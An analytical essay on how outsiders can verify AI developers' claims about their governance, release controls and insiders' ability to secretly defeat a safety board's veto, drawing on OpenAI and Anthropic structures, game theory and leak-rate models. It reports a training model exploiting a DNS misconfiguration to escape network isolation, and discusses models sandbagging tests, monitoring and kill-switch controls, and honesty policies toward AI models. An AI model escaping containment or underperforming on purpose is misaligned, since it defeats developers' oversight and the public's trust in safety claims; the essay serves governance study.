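# Verifying what an AI developer says about its organisation, its software and its insiders' ability to break a commitment in secret

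## What developers claim about themselves, and who needs to check it

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make public promises about how they will build and release those models. They support these promises by pointing to boards, contracts and internal software, most of which outsiders never see. Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true using more evidence than the claimant's word. The claims discussed here concern how things currently stand, including who holds power in the company, what its software does, and how hard it would be for its own staff to get around the arrangements it advertises.

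Suppose a developer promises to release no model until a safety board has approved it. For the promise to mean anything, several things must already be true when the developer makes it. The board must exist and have the legal power to refuse a release. The executives it can refuse must not be able to dismiss its members, or at least not secretly. The board must hear of every release in time and see genuine test results, and the developer must release the same model the board reviewed. The technical process for releasing a model must also wait for the board's approval. If two engineers and a vice-president can run that process by themselves, the board's veto depends on those three people choosing to respect it.

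The promise is a commitment, a statement about future conduct. The board with its veto is a commitment mechanism, an arrangement that makes the promise hard or damaging to break. Each condition in the previous paragraph is a present-tense claim, a statement about how things are inside the developer now, which is already true or false when somebody makes it.

Promises that involve no board also rest on such claims. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment describes a common type, the if-then commitment, in which the developer must have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay the model if necessary. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk with safeguards in place. Such a rule does little unless someone at the company is running the tests and reporting the scores honestly.

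OpenAI has also made a promise similar to the one about the safety board. In 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit) controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on the change. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI declares that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "has and will continue to have the authority" to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. This statement combines a claim about the committee's present authority with a commitment to preserve it.

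A power to halt releases is weaker than a rule that every release needs approval, because a committee can't halt a release it doesn't know about. The memorandum narrows this gap by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the Attorney General, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

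### Three kinds of claim

Some claims concern how the company is organised, such as who decides, who can veto and who can dismiss whom. OpenAI's conditions contain several. The nonprofit's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The safety committee, which had four members in late 2025 according to Fortune (2025), belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists his right to attend all its meetings and to receive whatever its directors regularly receive. The same conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, do not sit on the corporation's board. Until then, the nonprofit's board could consist almost entirely of the corporate directors it has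 the power to dismiss.

Documents can establish who holds a formal power, but not whether anyone uses it. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, judged the outcome a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), partly because the nonprofit could now halt a release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted another critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Both judgments can be right, because the nonprofit can hold a power without using it.

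In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the explanation to the company's head of safety systems and does not mention the committee. An outsider cannot tell from this account whether the committee forced the decision, agreed with it or had no part in it.

Anthropic, a rival developer, has a different design, in which an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's 2026 prospectus. It would have to act through the directors it picks. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's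 *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to seat its president on that committee.

Other claims concern how many insiders would have to act together to defeat a mechanism, meaning to disable or bypass it while outsiders still believe it works. An insider is anyone, including an executive, whose job gives them access or authority inside the developer. Anthropic's prospectus gives a related figure. A majority of the company's seven co-founders, or four people, will direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as also letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

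Those figures give the number of people needed for a lawful vote that leaves a record. Insiders acting together without colleagues or outsiders knowing would use other routes, such as access to the release process or to the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). A developer could base a figure for those routes on multi-party authorisation, a rule that several people must approve an action. The figure would be accurate only if no single administrator could switch the rule off.

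The remaining claims concern what the software does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) mostly makes claims of this kind. According to a Chinese summary, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI states that it trains its most advanced models in environments with no connection to the live internet, and that a system named Control Room can stop research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also claims to monitor all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations.

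Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An outsider with permission could test the 35-second figure in an afternoon, at least for the workloads she was shown. To test the word "all", she would need a complete list of training runs from a source other than the monitoring system whose coverage she doubts.

The safety board's veto depends on all of these facts. The developer's organisation gives the board the right to refuse a release, the software makes the release process wait for the board's answer, and the two together determine how many people could get round the board.

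### Four ways a statement can fail

The simplest failure is a lie, but leaving out an important fact can also mislead. The California memorandum has terms that cover both. The Attorney General's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having excluded no material facts, and OpenAI asserts that its information is accurate "in all material respects". But the closing paragraph records that the Attorney General is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI had lied, the state would have good grounds to act once it found out, but the memorandum contains little that would help it find out.

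A developer can make a false claim about its own systems in good faith. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and got past the barriers that should have kept it offline. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, Business Today reports, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. An engineer who had certified the day before that the run could not reach the internet would have been sincere but wrong. Questioning the engineer would not have revealed the error, which could only be found by testing the network.

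A true statement can also become outdated. When OpenAI (2024) set up its safety committee in May of that year, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, and the committee made recommendations to the full board. By September OpenAI had announced an independent committee without him, with authority to delay a release. That change made the mechanism stronger, but a later one could weaken it. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority. The public gets no such notice, so a reader of the 2025 text cannot assume it still holds.

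Other statements are too vague to test. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the press that the company has an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" before it releases a model. That may well be true, but no observation would show it to be false, so none can do much to support it. Vagueness is less risky for a developer than any of the other failures, because nobody can later prove the statement wrong.

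Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, the company announced its embedded assessors (outside staff who work inside the developer). Researchers complained that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Neither side can prove its point without an agreed list of what an employee can see.

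### Who relies on the claims, and what they can inspect

The public sees what a developer chooses to publish and what the law makes it publish. Details of Anthropic's voting structure became public because the company wants to sell shares. OpenAI has agreed to publish at least one report a year on progress towards its mission. Such documents mostly give the company's own account of its organisation.

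Unlike readers, customers can put any number of questions to a model and see whether it behaves as advertised. They cannot see what happens on the developer's servers. A law firm that sends confidential papers through an AI translation service can judge the translation for itself, but it has to take the developer's word on who keeps a copy.

Regulators come closest to checking the organisation itself. California's Attorney General may meet senior managers of OpenAI's corporation every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. He must receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and he can hire experts to review such transactions at OpenAI's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". These are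 real powers over corporate structure, but the California memorandum gives no right to inspect the software, so it does not help establish whether a release can physically go ahead without the committee.

Rival developers have a commercial reason to care whether these claims are true, since a company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that only claims to. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new threshold of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Each would first have to show that it can monitor its models well enough. But the best evidence of this lies in systems that companies guard from one another. A rival can try the released product and read the published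 papers, as any customer can, though it has more expertise to judge them.

A foreign state is less able to check a developer's claims than any of these. It can use the products and read the filings, but it has no legal power over the company, and it must consider that the developer's own government might help conceal a breach. Apart from what its intelligence services can learn, it can inspect only what an agreement allows.

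AI models are a more unusual audience for these claims. A developer may tell a model that a safety board oversees the company, or that a conversation is a test, and may want the model to act on that claim. The model can judge it only from its training data and the text it is given, and the developer influences both. Even a sincere policy of honesty towards models does not by itself give a model evidence it can check.

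### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Calls for developers to make checkable statements predate most of the arrangements described above. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing" because outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed the principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) proposed shifting attention to verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments, without requiring mathematical proof. The paper compared this to air travel, where passengers' trust depends on the laws, technology and institutions around the aircraft, and little on the manufacturer's publicity.

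The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and posed its problem as questions that different outsiders might ask. A user wants to know whether a privacy promise is true, a regulator wants to trace the steps that led to an accident, and a developer wants to know whether competitors are cutting corners. In answer the authors recommended ten mechanisms under three headings:

- Institutional: third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misuse it), bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
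- Software: audit trails that record how a system came about and what it did, interpretability (methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs), and privacy-preserving machine learning.
- Hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing, so that people outside industry can test what industry reports.

These headings group the methods of checking, which do not correspond neatly to the three kinds of claim. For example, an audit is an institutional mechanism but can examine software, and measuring computing power can reveal a project that is missing from the organisation chart.

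Brundage and colleagues acknowledged several limits to verification. Narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones people usually care about. For example, someone can check a system's score on one safety test, but not a general claim that the system is safe. Verifiable claims may still go unchecked if no customer or government insists on checking them. Even when a check exposes a false claim, the people harmed by that claim may lack the power to make the developer change course.

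Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the report, later helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI dismissed her and two colleagues in October 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni then urged the company, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors.

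## Why trust in a promise rests on facts about the present

Outsiders have to judge a promise, such as the one about the safety board, by what already exists. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a developer makes a promise, nobody can yet observe whether it will keep it.
2. Outsiders can observe, at least in principle, the mechanism that should enforce the promise, how hard insiders would find it to disable that mechanism, and what the people in charge stand to gain by breaking their word.
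3. A mechanism makes a promise more credible only to someone who believes that the mechanism exists and works.
4. The developer's own description of the mechanism is one more statement from the same speaker.
5. An outsider who does not believe that description therefore gains no reason from it to believe the promise.

The outsider may still trust the developer because it has kept earlier promises, or because it would gain little by breaking this one. But the safety board adds nothing to her confidence until she has some independent reason to think the board can stop a release.

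### A worked example with invented numbers

An imaginary developer makes a promise that depends on its safety board's veto. An outsider thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the veto exists. If it does, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that insiders cannot secretly defeat it. If that is also true, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the veto covers the kind of release the promise is about. She puts the probability that the developer will keep its promise at 0.95 if all three conditions hold and 0.5 otherwise.

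The chance that all the conditions hold is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504. The chance that the developer keeps its promise is then 0.504 × 0.95 + 0.496 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

Suppose an inspector examines the company's legal documents and release software, and the outsider raises her estimates of the veto's existence and its resistance to defeat to 0.95 each. Her confidence in the promise rises to about 0.87. Suppose instead that there is no inspection, but the chief executive persuades her that the company would never break a promise while a working veto stood in the way. She raises her estimate that it would keep the promise in that case from 0.95 to 1, but her confidence in the promise rises only to about 0.75. It rises less because she already thought a working veto would almost certainly hold; she doubted whether the company had one.

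Let m be the chance that all the conditions hold, k the chance that the developer keeps its promise when they do, and f the chance that it keeps the promise when they don't. The developer then keeps its promise with probability f + (k − f) × m. Evidence about the mechanism changes m, so the value of that evidence depends on k − f, which is how much a working mechanism changes the chance that the developer keeps its promise.

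| Imaginary developer | k | f | At the start | After a favourable inspection | If k rises to 1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Would probably break an unenforced promise | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Would probably keep the promise anyway | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Has a veto that often fails even when it is in place | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

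Inspection helps most with a developer that would probably break an unenforced promise, and very little with one that would keep its word anyway. If the veto is weak, the outsider would do better to ask for a stronger one. In the original example, even if she were certain that the veto exists and resists defeat, her confidence would be only about 0.91, because she would still be unsure which releases it covers.

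These figures also assume that the inspection goes well. Suppose an inspector can find out for certain whether the veto exists, but nothing else. There is a 0.7 chance that he finds it, which raises the outsider's confidence to 0.82, and a 0.3 chance that he doesn't, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is still 0.73, so before the inspection she has no reason to expect it to make her more confident. She gains by learning which case she is in before she relies on the promise.

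### When unsupported words carry information

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with interests of his own. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two groups. In one, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can check what he says. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, he can say anything without penalty.

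*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a sender who knows some fact and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. In equilibrium (when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone), the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

An example using a formula from *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky's 2024 MIT lecture notes) shows why precise claims fail. Suppose a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to estimate it correctly, while the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the public believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each, so the public cannot believe them. The developer can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The public then estimates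 0.15 if told "below" and 0.65 if told "above". A developer whose true number is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. At any other number, it prefers the true message. If the developer wanted the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and the public would learn nothing.

A developer's claims about its commitment mechanisms are often uninformative. If asked whether insiders could secretly disable its board's veto, a developer would like outsiders to believe that they couldn't, whether or not that is true. According to Wolitzky, cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same one of two responses regardless of the facts, because an honest company and a dishonest one then make the same statement.

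*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games (2009)* reports laboratory experiments in which senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as Sobel and Crawford's model predicts, but still somewhat more than it predicts. This gives an outsider some reason to listen to a developer's unsupported word. It is hard to say how much, because participants in an experiment speak for themselves, while lawyers and a press office review a company's public statements.

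Wolitzky also describes two ways of getting information from a speaker who always wants the same thing. One is to ask for a comparison. A seller who has two products and only cares about making a sale has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might be honest about which of two safeguards is stronger if it didn't care which one outsiders relied on. Wolitzky doubts this is robust, because even a slight private preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

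The other way is to question two informed people separately and to respond to any disagreement in a way that both would dislike. Each then has a reason to tell the truth if he expects the other to. This works only if they haven't agreed on a story beforehand, which two executives of the same company could easily do.

### When silence counts against the speaker

A listener who can check statements is in a much stronger position. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them later, so lying is pointless. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, she should expect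 an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may be as vague as he likes but may not say anything false. The buyer assumes that the salesman is withholding information because it is bad for his product, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman therefore discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

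The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose board minutes a regulator could read. If the developer released 12 models in a year and stated that the board had reviewed "at least nine", everyone would take the number to be nine. If it gave no number, people would suspect that the board had reviewed none. Grossman concluded that where checking is free and certain, a ban on lying is enough, so the state need not order sellers to disclose anything.

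The argument relies on several assumptions that are doubtful for AI developers. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an outsider who sees one successful security test usually can't tell how many unsuccessful ones the company ran.

The developer may also not have the information. If it declines to say how many people could bypass its release controls, perhaps nobody there has worked it out. This possibility makes silence weaker evidence that the developer is hiding something. Milgrom suggests a model in which the buyer doesn't know how much the salesman knows, but he does not develop it.

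Grossman's result holds only if disclosure has almost no downside. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, so a company with excellent security has a legitimate reason to keep quiet, and one with poor security can give the same reason. The result also doesn't apply to claims too vague to test, such as Grossman's example of a doctor calling himself the best ulcer doctor in the world.

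Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of a salesman's facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A reasonable buyer then assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. An auditor with time to read only five of forty test reports should therefore choose the five herself.

Grossman proposes a warranty for products whose quality nobody can check. A buyer can't measure how well a manufacturer built a car, but she can see whether it breaks down, and a manufacturer confident in its work can afford to promise free repairs. A buyer should take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead her. A developer could similarly agree to pay a large sum if anyone found that it had bypassed its safety board. But a secret bypass, unlike a breakdown, produces nothing for an outsider to notice.

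### Costly signals and binding arrangements

A statement can also be informative if it is harder for a dishonest speaker to make than for an honest one. Milgrom summarises the best-known case, Michael Spence's account of education, in which talented workers get more schooling than others to show employers their talent. The signal works if a less able worker needs more effort to earn the same degree.

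CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a pledge to test models.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start, as when an organisation builds a large testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due later, for example under an arrangement for continuing verification of AI systems or for accounting for the use of chips in data centres.
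- Reducible costs also fall due at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. An investment in more interpretable models is an example.

A developer loses nothing by breaking a public pledge if nobody finds out, so a pledge meant to bind the developer depends on the same facts about detection as the original promise. A testing facility proves that the developer spent the money, but a developer that intended to ignore the results might still build one if it thought the publicity was worth the money. Continuing verification is more useful because it gives outsiders fresh evidence as well as placing a burden on the developer. CSET warns that audiences can misread such signals, and that companies may weigh the losses and expenses involved differently from governments.

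Binding oneself is a stronger measure than incurring a loss to show that one is sincere. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examines how a negotiator can gain by giving up some of his own freedom. A house buyer who has made an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay above a certain price can truthfully tell the seller that a higher price would ruin him. This helps him only if the seller knows about the bet and believes it is enforceable, since merely claiming to have made one is cheap talk.

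Governments face the same problem when they borrow, since a ruler who can change the law can also decide not to repay. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the institutions that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained lasting power over the Crown, allowed the English government to commit credibly to respecting property rights. Their evidence comes from capital markets, where investors had their own money at stake. Historians have since disputed how much of the change in borrowing the constitution explains. Still, lenders could see that Parliament met and that the Crown needed its consent for taxes. An AI developer's staff may know as much about their own safety board, but outsiders usually do not.

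### The mechanism and its context

Verification always leaves something to take on trust. An inspector can examine the mechanism itself, but she relies on a wider set of facts, the context, to interpret her findings.

Suppose a developer's release software blocks any model without a digital signature from the safety board. An inspector can read the code and try to publish an unsigned model. If every attempt fails, she has good evidence that the signature check works. She has learned much less about whether the board's members hold the signing keys themselves or leave them with an assistant who works for the chief executive. She may not know of a second system that sends models directly to large customers. The word "release" in the promise may also not cover a model the company gives only to its own staff, even if thousands of them use it.

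Engineers can test a mechanism, sometimes very thoroughly. Knowledge of the context comes from contracts, interviews, organisation charts and general experience of how companies behave, and is rarely as certain. In the worked example, the 0.9 for coverage was an estimate of this kind, and inspecting the software did not change it. Either the mechanism or the context can fail without the other. The mechanism failed in September 2026, when a misconfiguration let OpenAI's model past its network barriers. If a developer kept its barrier in perfect order but trained its most capable model in another data centre, that would be a failure of context.

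It also matters whether a mechanism acts before or after a breach. A signature check blocks an unauthorised release, whereas a log only reveals it later. Finding out an hour later may be good enough if the company can still withdraw the model from its servers, but it is of little use if the company has published the weights, because anyone may have copied them by then.

### Objections to the argument

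Companies keep many promises that nobody inspects. One explanation is that sellers expect future prices to exceed their costs, so they keep quality high to protect those profits (Klein and Leffler, 1981, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, as summarised in Rasmusen, 1989, *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*). On this view, a developer's reputation and the threat of legal penalties might be enough to make it keep its promises without inspection.

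Law and reputation can support trust in a promise if a breach would soon become public. If a developer promises to publish a safety report with every model, for example, anyone can see whether the report has appeared. Law and reputation are weaker deterrents when a breach could stay secret. Suppose that discovery would cost a developer $10 billion in lost business and fines, but the chance of discovery is one in ten. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a breach that gains more than that is worth the risk in purely financial terms. The chance of discovery depends on facts about the present, such as whether the company keeps reliable logs and whether its staff are free to speak. Law and reputation therefore make inspection more powerful, because the developer could be penalised for what an inspector finds, but they cannot replace inspection where a breach could stay hidden.

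Another objection is that a statement that is true now does not bind a developer's future managers. Anthropic, for instance, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. An inspector who had confirmed every detail of the earlier policy could not have prevented this.

How easily managers can change a rule is a fact about the present. In an article extracted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, North and Weingast argue that a rule the sovereign can readily revise has very different effects from the same rule when he can't revise it. Similarly, a board that the chief executive can easily abolish offers little protection next year, even if it works perfectly today. An outsider should therefore ask who can amend the safety policy, whose consent they need and whether anyone outside must be told first.

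But somebody may be able to change the amendment procedure too, so the chain of procedures has to end with a party the managers do not control, such as a court or a state attorney general. Verification also goes out of date. If there is a 2% chance each month that a company changes a mechanism without telling anyone, the chance that the mechanism is unchanged after a year is about 78%. Outsiders therefore need to repeat the check or secure a reliable right to be told about changes.

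Some people object to the idea of trusting or distrusting a company. A developer consists of executives, directors, employees, contractors and investors, who want different things and control different decisions, so these critics think it is a mistake to ask whether the developer is honest as if it were one person.

The character of the people one happens to know at a company is a poor basis for judging the company. An outsider may have good reason to trust a particular safety researcher, but that researcher may have no say over releases. Even if every employee is sincere, the company can break a promise when the people who made it lose a vote or leave. A company can also keep its promises despite having some dishonest staff, if a breach would need the help of colleagues who would refuse or report it.

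A company still makes decisions and issues statements, however, and outsiders have to decide whether to rely on them. The argument about promises requires them to know which people could make a particular statement false and whether anyone else would notice, but it does not require the company to have a single character. The objection gives outsiders a further reason to check specific claims about who can do what, because they can learn so little from a spokesman's sincerity.

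### Promises to AI models

An AI model may have no source of information outside its developer's control, and the developer can also put it in an artificial situation that looks real.

This becomes a practical problem if developers want to make agreements with their models. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, considers future systems whose goals differ from their developers' but that could still gain from cooperating. A developer might offer such a model computing time, or money for a cause, in return for revealing its real goals or for not deliberately doing badly on a test. The offer will influence the model only if the model expects the developer to honour it.

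Finnveden accepts that developers have good reasons to tell models things that aren't true. They may train a model on false information about weapons, mislead it about the security around it, or test how it responds to a fake opportunity to seize power. He thinks these practices need not destroy trust, because a developer could tell its models that some of what they see on these subjects is false, without saying which parts.

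Behavioural research is harder to reconcile with honesty. Researchers learn about models by putting them in a great variety of invented situations, and a model that knows this may suspect that any offer of payment is one more experiment. Finnveden makes three proposals for dealing with this:

- No deception about deals: the developer never lies to models about offers of cooperation, and avoids experiments that closely resemble such offers. He admits that the boundary is vague.
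- An honesty string: the developer chooses a particular sequence of characters and promises never to deceive a model when that sequence is present, except in the initial stage of training on large amounts of text. Software removes the string from what ordinary users type, so that they can't misuse it.
- Compensation: if a model acts against its own interests to help people, especially because someone deceived it, the developer will try to make good the harm later. To make this possible, the developer keeps a copy of the model and preferably a record of the conversation.

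A model that believed in the compensation policy could accept an offer without knowing whether it was real, since it would expect to be no worse off either way. But compensation is also a promise about the future, so the model would have to believe that promise instead of the offer.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into a rough draft of rules for an imaginary developer called MAGMA. The company reserves a pair of tags and commits never to lie in any statement between them, with two exceptions. False statements between the tags may appear in the initial training data, so that models can learn from genuine discussions of the policy. Researchers may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model must withstand any input and the company cannot filter out the tags, but they must first train that model not to rely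 on the tags.

Only designated administrators may use the tags, and filters block everyone else. The company logs every authorised use and every unauthorised use it discovers. Each quarter a compliance officer reviews these uses and publishes a report on whether the company followed the rules. The draft encourages staff to report violations and forbids retaliation against those who do. The company also promises not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that do not know about the policy, even without the tags, with a similar exception for testing. The draft states only an intention on compensation, but it commits the company to keeping the weights of released models and the records of experiments that involved deception.

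These controls are sensible, and most of them would give a human auditor some assurance. For the model, though, their value depends on whether the company has really adopted the policy. Forethought acknowledges that the policy only works if the model believes this. The company can't prove the policy is genuine by sending a tagged message, because the tags are only trustworthy if the policy is already genuine. A researcher could invent an entire honesty policy for an experiment and show it to a model that had never heard of the real one.

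Forethought's main answer is for companies to adopt a policy now, so that people discuss and criticise it online and later models may find those discussions in their training data or on the internet. Under the draft, the company would also train models on its own internal records of the policy, including logs, code and staff conversations, and would not remove evidence of violations. A company could fabricate all of this. Forethought thinks advanced models could plausibly tell real conversations from synthetic ones, or judge that a company is unlikely to go to so much trouble, but it offers no test of either idea. Developers have already trained models on fabricated documents to study how false beliefs take hold, and a model that knows about this research has reason to doubt such evidence.

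Cryptography does not yet solve the problem. A company could keep its honesty string secret and publish a hash, a short code computed from the string that anyone can use to confirm a match. A match would show that the string given to the model is the one the company publicly committed to. But a model can't easily compute the hash without an external tool, and the company could make that tool return a false answer. Finnveden found the same difficulty with secret keys and knows of no scheme that would let a language model verify one by itself.

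The draft mentions a variant in which the company signs a contract to pay penalties if it violates the policy. Outsiders could enforce such a contract and check the compliance officer's reports against what employees tell them. Their findings might reach a later model through its training data, if the developer left them in.

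## How many people a secret breach would need

A developer may claim that its insiders would find it hard to collude against its commitment mechanisms. That claim becomes testable once the developer specifies who would have to take part, who else would notice, how long the secret would have to last, and what each participant would gain or risk.

Suppose a developer's release software blocks any model without the safety board's digital signature. One engineer can edit the signature check, a second must approve the edit, and neither would act without an order from a vice-president, so a secret breach would need three people. Another 40 people can read the record of changes, and any of them might notice the edit. An inspector can check both numbers against the company's list of permissions and ask the first engineer to try making the edit alone.

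How long the secret must last depends on the breach. If the three start selling an unapproved model to the public, the board will probably hear of it that day. If they only let staff use it inside the company, the secret may have to last for years.

Money affects who would agree. Suppose the first engineer would gain $1 million if the secret held and lose $10 million in pay, shares and legal costs if it came out. In purely financial terms, she should refuse unless the chance of exposure is below one in eleven. A vice-president who stands to gain or lose $100 million would accept any chance of exposure below one in two. He could also offer the engineer another $4 million if the secret held, and she would then accept a risk of up to one in three. An inspector can find out who owns shares, who sets bonuses and who can dismiss whom, although she can't measure anyone's conscience.

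### The chance that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how the chance of exposure grows with the size of a group and the age of its secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, his formula is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people keeping it, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives a yearly rate of leaks, and the rest of the formula converts that rate into the chance of at least one leak in t years. For small groups, L is very close to N × p × t, so doubling either the group or the time roughly doubles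 the risk.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was using unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to find p.

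| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He chose high headcounts, including the entire staff of the National Security Agency, to make people look as good at keeping secrets as the evidence allowed. For the same reason, he used the lowest of the three rates, about 4 in a million, to judge the conspiracy theories.

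At that rate, a group of 20 has about a 0.04% chance of exposure over five years, and a group of 2,000 has about a 4% chance. The FBI rate gives much higher figures:

| Group, over five years | At the lowest rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 people | 4.0% | 86% |

News coverage of the paper focused on large conspiracies, which the model shows to be fragile. If faking the moon landings had needed all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years. But by the same formula, a small group is very unlikely to be exposed. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% risk of exposure, and 20 people would need more than 600 years to reach that risk. The 600-year figure is too extreme to take literally, but Grimes does attribute lasting secrecy mainly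 to small numbers of participants. Three people are enough to defeat the imaginary release software.

The formula leaves out discovery by anyone outside the group. If an inspector visits once a year and has a 10% chance each time of finding the breach, she has about a 41% chance of finding it within five years. That is roughly a thousand times the chance that one of 20 participants leaks it, assuming the lowest leak rate. With 2,000 participants, her chance is only about ten times theirs. Inspection therefore adds most where the developer's staff are least likely to expose a breach themselves.

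### Objections to the leak rate

The original paper's general formula was wrong for groups that shrink over time, as when participants die. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers discussed a flaw in the method within a week of publication. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size, including the two worked cases, stayed the same.

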